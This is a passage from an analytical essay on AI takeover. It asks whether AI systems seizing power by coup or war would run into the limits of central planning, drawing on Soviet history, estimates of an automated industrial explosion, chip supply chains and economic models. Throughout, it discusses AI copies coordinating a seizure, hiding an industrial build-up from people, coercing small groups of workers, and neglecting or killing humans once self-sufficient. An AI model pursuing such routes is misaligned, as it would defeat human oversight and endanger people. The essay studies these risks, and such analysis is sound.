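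A coup is the closest match if AI systems already run much of the armed forces, government and industry. Coups depend heavily on what each participant expects the others to do, and copies of an AI system may be good at reaching a common decision. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, 2024) finds that the largest group of agents able to agree on an arbitrary choice grows exponentially with the model's language ability. For the best models, this group was already larger than a typical informal human group. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes agents that came to agree without being instructed or rewarded to do so. But choosing between two meaningless options is much easier than deciding to take a serious risk, and a coup would also depend on people and on AI systems with other aims.

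In a coup of this kind, the AI systems would use authority they already had and would not need to build much, so the limits of planning would hardly affect the seizure. The argument's conclusion would then be right, even though its comparison with priority projects would be poor.

War is the closer match if people discover the attempt early and AI systems have to build up their strength while fighting. Weapons production would still be a narrow task, but a long war needs much more than weapons, as the Soviet Union found in 1942. AI copies wouldn't need food, but they would need electricity, replacement chips and machinery, and the industries that make them. In a long war, they could run into the limits of planning before they won.

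## Would planning limits matter only after a seizure?

AI copies might run into the limits of planning before they had to govern, depending on who keeps industry running and for how long. A long war would bring those limits on sooner than a coup would.

### While people still run the factories

After a quick seizure, most farms, factories and power stations could carry on much as before. Managers would still know their suppliers and shops would still charge prices, so the new rulers would have to plan very little in the first few weeks. They would mainly need people to keep working, which the Berlin plotters of 1920 failed to achieve.

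Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. If they killed everyone then, they would destroy themselves, because nobody would be left to repair the power grid. To survive alone, they would have to be what Cotra calls self-sufficient, able to go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

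In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered delivery robots and self-driving cars, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty. Lee accepts Cotra's guess that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, though nobody has made a proper count.

Some of that work is much more urgent than the rest. A gas-fired power station shuts down soon after its gas supply stops, while chips can run for years. If a tenth of an AI population's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 73 percent of the original chips would still work after three years and 35 percent after ten. The rulers would need power workers and repair crews immediately, but could do without new chips for some time.

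They might also need fewer skilled people than the present number suggests. Lee expects that an AI could direct a whole society through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots can do everything people do, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra worries most about the point when AI systems need only thousands or hundreds of people, because a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough.

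### Building an economy first

AI systems that couldn't count on human workers would have to build their own mines, factories, power stations and robots before seizing power, or while fighting for it. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast this could happen, using tables that record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. If machines replaced all workers and nearly all output went into making more machines, physical output could double about once a year with existing methods.

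Reaching that speed would take several years, because today's economy mostly serves consumers and makes few of the machines that make other machines. In Binder's longer study, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, an ideal planner shifts the American economy towards the fastest-growing mix of industries without cutting anyone's current consumption. The output of energy, the slowest essential industry to expand, indicates how far the shift has gone.

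| Years until energy output reaches | Twice today's level | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment used as much as now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Equipment used around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Including factory construction time raises the 2.4 years to about 4. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* argues that growth could be faster if engineers redesigned production to run without human workers.

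Binder assumes a planner that knows exactly what every industry needs and whose orders everyone carries out. The delays in the table therefore come from the physical work of making equipment, so even an AI population that planned perfectly would still need years. The mistakes that real planners make would add to these delays.

It would need longer still if it had to hide what it was doing. Binder also gives a simpler model, in which the existing economy hands over a share *s* of its output each year to a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The time until that sector has a fraction *f* of the capital in today's economy is

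*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gκf*/*s*).

Here *g* is the automated sector's own growth rate and *κ* is the existing economy's capital, measured in years of output. This table uses assumed values of 3 for *κ* and 0.6 for *g*. At that growth rate, the sector would double about every 14 months by itself.

| Share of output handed over each year | Time to a tenth of today's capital | Time to match today's capital |
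|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.4 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.1% | 8.7 years | 12.5 years |

The United States now puts about 13 percent of its output into buildings and equipment, so nobody could divert that much unnoticed. A project taking 0.1 percent might escape attention for a while, but it would need more than eight years to become a tenth as large as the existing economy. An army of drones might require much less industry than that, and so take less time.

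A long build-up wouldn't necessarily run into the limits of central planning, though, because the AI systems could buy what they needed. Binder expects investors to bid for machinery and construction workers as soon as AI can run factories profitably. Steel and labour would then move into robot production largely in response to prices. *The Industrial Explosion* predicts an earlier stage, in which AI systems direct human workers and raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

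Planning would become a serious constraint before the seizure if the AI systems lost access to this market. This could happen if they had to work in secret, or if people discovered them and stopped selling to them. They would then have to decide for themselves which factories got scarce materials such as copper, perhaps while under attack.

### How narrow is a goal like making chips?

AI rulers would have every reason to put chips first, and chips seem like a suitable goal for a priority project because they are easy to count and test. But making them takes a long chain of very different industries. Miners dig up unusually pure quartz, refiners turn it into silicon, and other firms slice the silicon into thin wafers. Chip factories then print circuits on the wafers with lithography machines, which use light to draw extremely fine patterns. The finished chips need buildings, cooling and a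 great deal of electricity to run.

Only a few places can do some of these jobs. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) counts at least 50 points in the chain where a single region has more than 65 percent of the world market. According to CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, three firms reportedly had 70 percent of the market for chip-design software in 2021. An earlier Semiconductor Industry Association study estimated that building a complete chain in every region would take at least 1 trillion dollars of extra investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 percent. AI rulers who controlled only one country would have to pay part of that cost, while rulers of the whole world could keep using the existing factories as long as shipping continued.

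The supply chain extends to helium, which chipmakers use to carry heat away and which comes mostly from processing natural gas. Qatar produced about 30 percent of the world's supply until Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz during its war with Israel and the United States. According to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026), Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88 percent of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) quotes an American energy official's warning that helium could become a "single point of failure".

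A chemist who spoke to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) in November had not heard of any chip plant closing for lack of helium. Early in the war, the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix had said that it had ample stocks and several suppliers. Some other uses of helium can also be reduced, since hospitals can refit scanners to recycle it and balloons are not essential. A planner who put chips first could order the same choices, as Soviet officials found easy to do.

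An input is much harder to replace when there are no other users to take it from. If the only factory that makes a certain lens burns down, a planner can't get more of those lenses by cutting back other production. Giving priority to chips, like giving priority to Soviet weapons that drew on every branch of industry, helps only if someone is already making the necessary inputs.

Another scarce input is knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from spoiling the wafers. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on this work by then, since automating it would be profitable, and that more capable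 systems could relearn the rest by trial and error.

Cotra and Lee could both be right about different parts of the supply chain. Chip factories are valuable enough to justify special training, but companies have less reason to automate every small supplier of valves, filters and mining parts. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over those jobs, while Lee thinks they would leave the last few percent of the work, scattered across the world, to people. A mine in Chile that needs a person for one task in a hundred would still need that person on site.

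AI rulers might also settle for a simpler supply chain than the present one, which companies developed to make chips cheaply. Electron beams, for instance, can draw very fine circuits without the most complicated lithography machines, but they work far too slowly to compete commercially. Rulers who didn't have to make a profit could build huge numbers of these slow machines. That would ease the shortage of specialised equipment but require much more floor space, metal and power.

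### Rulers without customers

An economy that supported only AI systems would still have to make thousands of different things, but it wouldn't have to make shoes in ten sizes. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* calculates what the fastest-growing automated economy would produce.

| Share of output | United States today | Fastest-growing automated economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
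| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Most of this resembles what the Soviet Union was relatively good at supplying, such as metal, heavy machinery and new factories. Electronics is the important exception. Since robots and data centres make up only about 2 percent of output, most of the planning would concern the industries that supply them.

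The table leaves out human consumers because the calculation assumes that all output goes into growth. Whether AI rulers would need to provide for people depends on how much human work they still used. The Soviet war economy nearly collapsed in 1942 partly because it also had to feed its weapons workers. If AI systems depended on 30 million workers, and each worker supported two other people, the rulers would have to feed and house 90 million. Supplying those people would require farmers, lorry drivers and fertiliser plants, and the rulers would have to provide for the workers in these jobs too.

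Even several times that number would be a small part of the world's 8 billion people, so bad planning could leave most of humanity short of food without endangering the rulers. The North Korean government survived a famine in much the same way, by feeding the people it depended on. Once machines did all the work, the rulers wouldn't need to feed anyone else. Binder compares such rulers to states that live on oil revenue, which can often ignore their citizens because they don't need them for taxes or soldiers as other governments do.

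Such neglect would be a choice. Binder calculates that an automated economy could reinvest just half its output and still double in size every 20 months, and the supply of goods for people would grow equally fast. Once the economy was rich enough, rulers who cared at all about human welfare could waste resources as Soviet planners did and still feed everyone.

AI rulers could also leave farms and shops alone, so that they wouldn't have to plan what people need, such as how many shoes each town requires. The Bolsheviks allowed private trade again in 1921 without giving up power, and new rulers could keep markets from the first day and collect what they needed through taxes. They would run some risk, because people with their own income and businesses have more means to resist.

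The failures of Soviet planning therefore give little reason to expect AI rule to collapse. Such failures would threaten it mainly while the rulers still relied on many people, treated them badly and had abolished the markets that supplied them.

### Would AI planners face the same limits?

So far this comparison has assumed that AI systems would plan about as badly as people. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives reasons to expect AI systems to plan better. It starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 objection that economic knowledge is too scattered for planners to gather.

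In their model, a headquarters works with two local managers, each of whom runs a café. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify this effort in advance. Afterwards everyone bargains over the proceeds, and each party's share depends on what it could have earned with fewer partners. A manager who owns the café can still earn money from it if the bargaining fails, and so has more reason to make the effort. But if headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which makes everyone's effort more valuable.

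Call the gain from coordination *λ*. If *λ* is 1.5, a manager's effort adds one and a half times as much when headquarters directs both cafés together. Call *α* the share of the effort's value that a manager could get alone. The bargaining rule gives a manager these incentives, leaving out a part that is the same in both cases:

- If headquarters owns the cafés: *λ*/6
- If the manager owns the café: 1/6 + *α*/2

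Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive when *λ* is greater than 1 + 3*α*. It also encourages headquarters to invest more. If *α* is 0.2, central ownership is better overall whenever *λ* is above 1.6, and it could be better at lower values of *λ* too.

Hayek's objection applies when only the manager knows what the neighbourhood likes. Headquarters can't use the second café's equipment without the second manager's knowledge, so it gains nothing from owning both cafés when it makes a deal with one manager, and local ownership is always better. AI could change this by turning the managers' knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, for instance from sales records. Central ownership would then be worthwhile again under the earlier condition.

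Headquarters also has to process what it learns. Suppose there are *N* cafés and it can handle only *K* of them at once. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better whenever

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 21 cafés and *α* at 0.5, a headquarters that can handle seven of them needs a *λ* above 4.65. If AI lets it handle all 21, a *λ* above 1.55 is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to companies that moved in this direction long before modern AI. In the 1980s a computer system at the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies scheduled when each shop mixed dough and handed out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store stocked. These are good examples of planning inside a firm, but they are weaker evidence about an economy with a single owner, because both companies bought flour and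 lorries at market prices and had competitors who could take their customers.

The model also barely covers the period just after a seizure. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that local decisions may work better in turbulent times, when people have to react quickly to things headquarters hasn't seen. Data from before a seizure could be misleading if half the suppliers had closed and customers were hoarding food. AI rulers might therefore plan worst in this period, when they most needed to restore production.

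### Copies that don't bargain

The café managers need an incentive because they care about their own income. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) argues that copies of one AI wouldn't have this problem. Companies stop growing at some size partly because employees hide information, pursue their own careers and need supervision. Copies with the same values could ask one another for the truth, so one AI might run a whole economy more efficiently than many competing firms. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, managers who cared only about total output would make the effort regardless of who owned the cafés.

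The researcher Rohin Shah replied that agents with shared values still need time and effort to communicate. In Shah's experience of large companies, the main difficulty was that the overall plan was too big and complicated to understand. Dai answered that one AI could divide the economy into units that charged each other efficient prices, and close those that lost money without benefiting the rest. The AI would be using something like a market inside its organisation. Dai remained somewhat uncertain, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that agents with identical values could still coordinate badly.

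Recent tests by Anthropic give some support to that doubt. Most of the groups of four agents it tested failed to pool even the few facts they had been given, whereas *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that AI firms will share all unwritten knowledge among millions of copies.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* makes a more basic objection, that some economic knowledge doesn't exist until people trade and compete. In 1979 Sony launched the Walkman, a portable tape player that couldn't record, even though its market research had found no demand for one. People came to want it partly because they could buy it. Planners couldn't have found that demand in existing data, however much computing power they had.

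This objection is convincing for new consumer goods, which AI rulers might have no reason to supply. It matters less for chips and power stations, because engineers can build rival designs and test them, as the Soviet atomic project did with its enrichment machines. But tests alone can't settle the choice between a design that saves copper and one that saves electricity, because that depends on what copper and electricity are worth in every other use. Dai's internal prices might reflect those values if the units setting them had tried enough alternatives to know what each material was worth to them.

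If AI did make central control more efficient, central planning could begin before any seizure. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* suggests that some governments would nationalise their industries and put them under a single AI to outgrow their rivals. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in such a race. People would see the shortages caused by bad planning while they could still take control back. If the planning went well, however, the AI would already be running the factories, and its copies could seize power without first building an economy.
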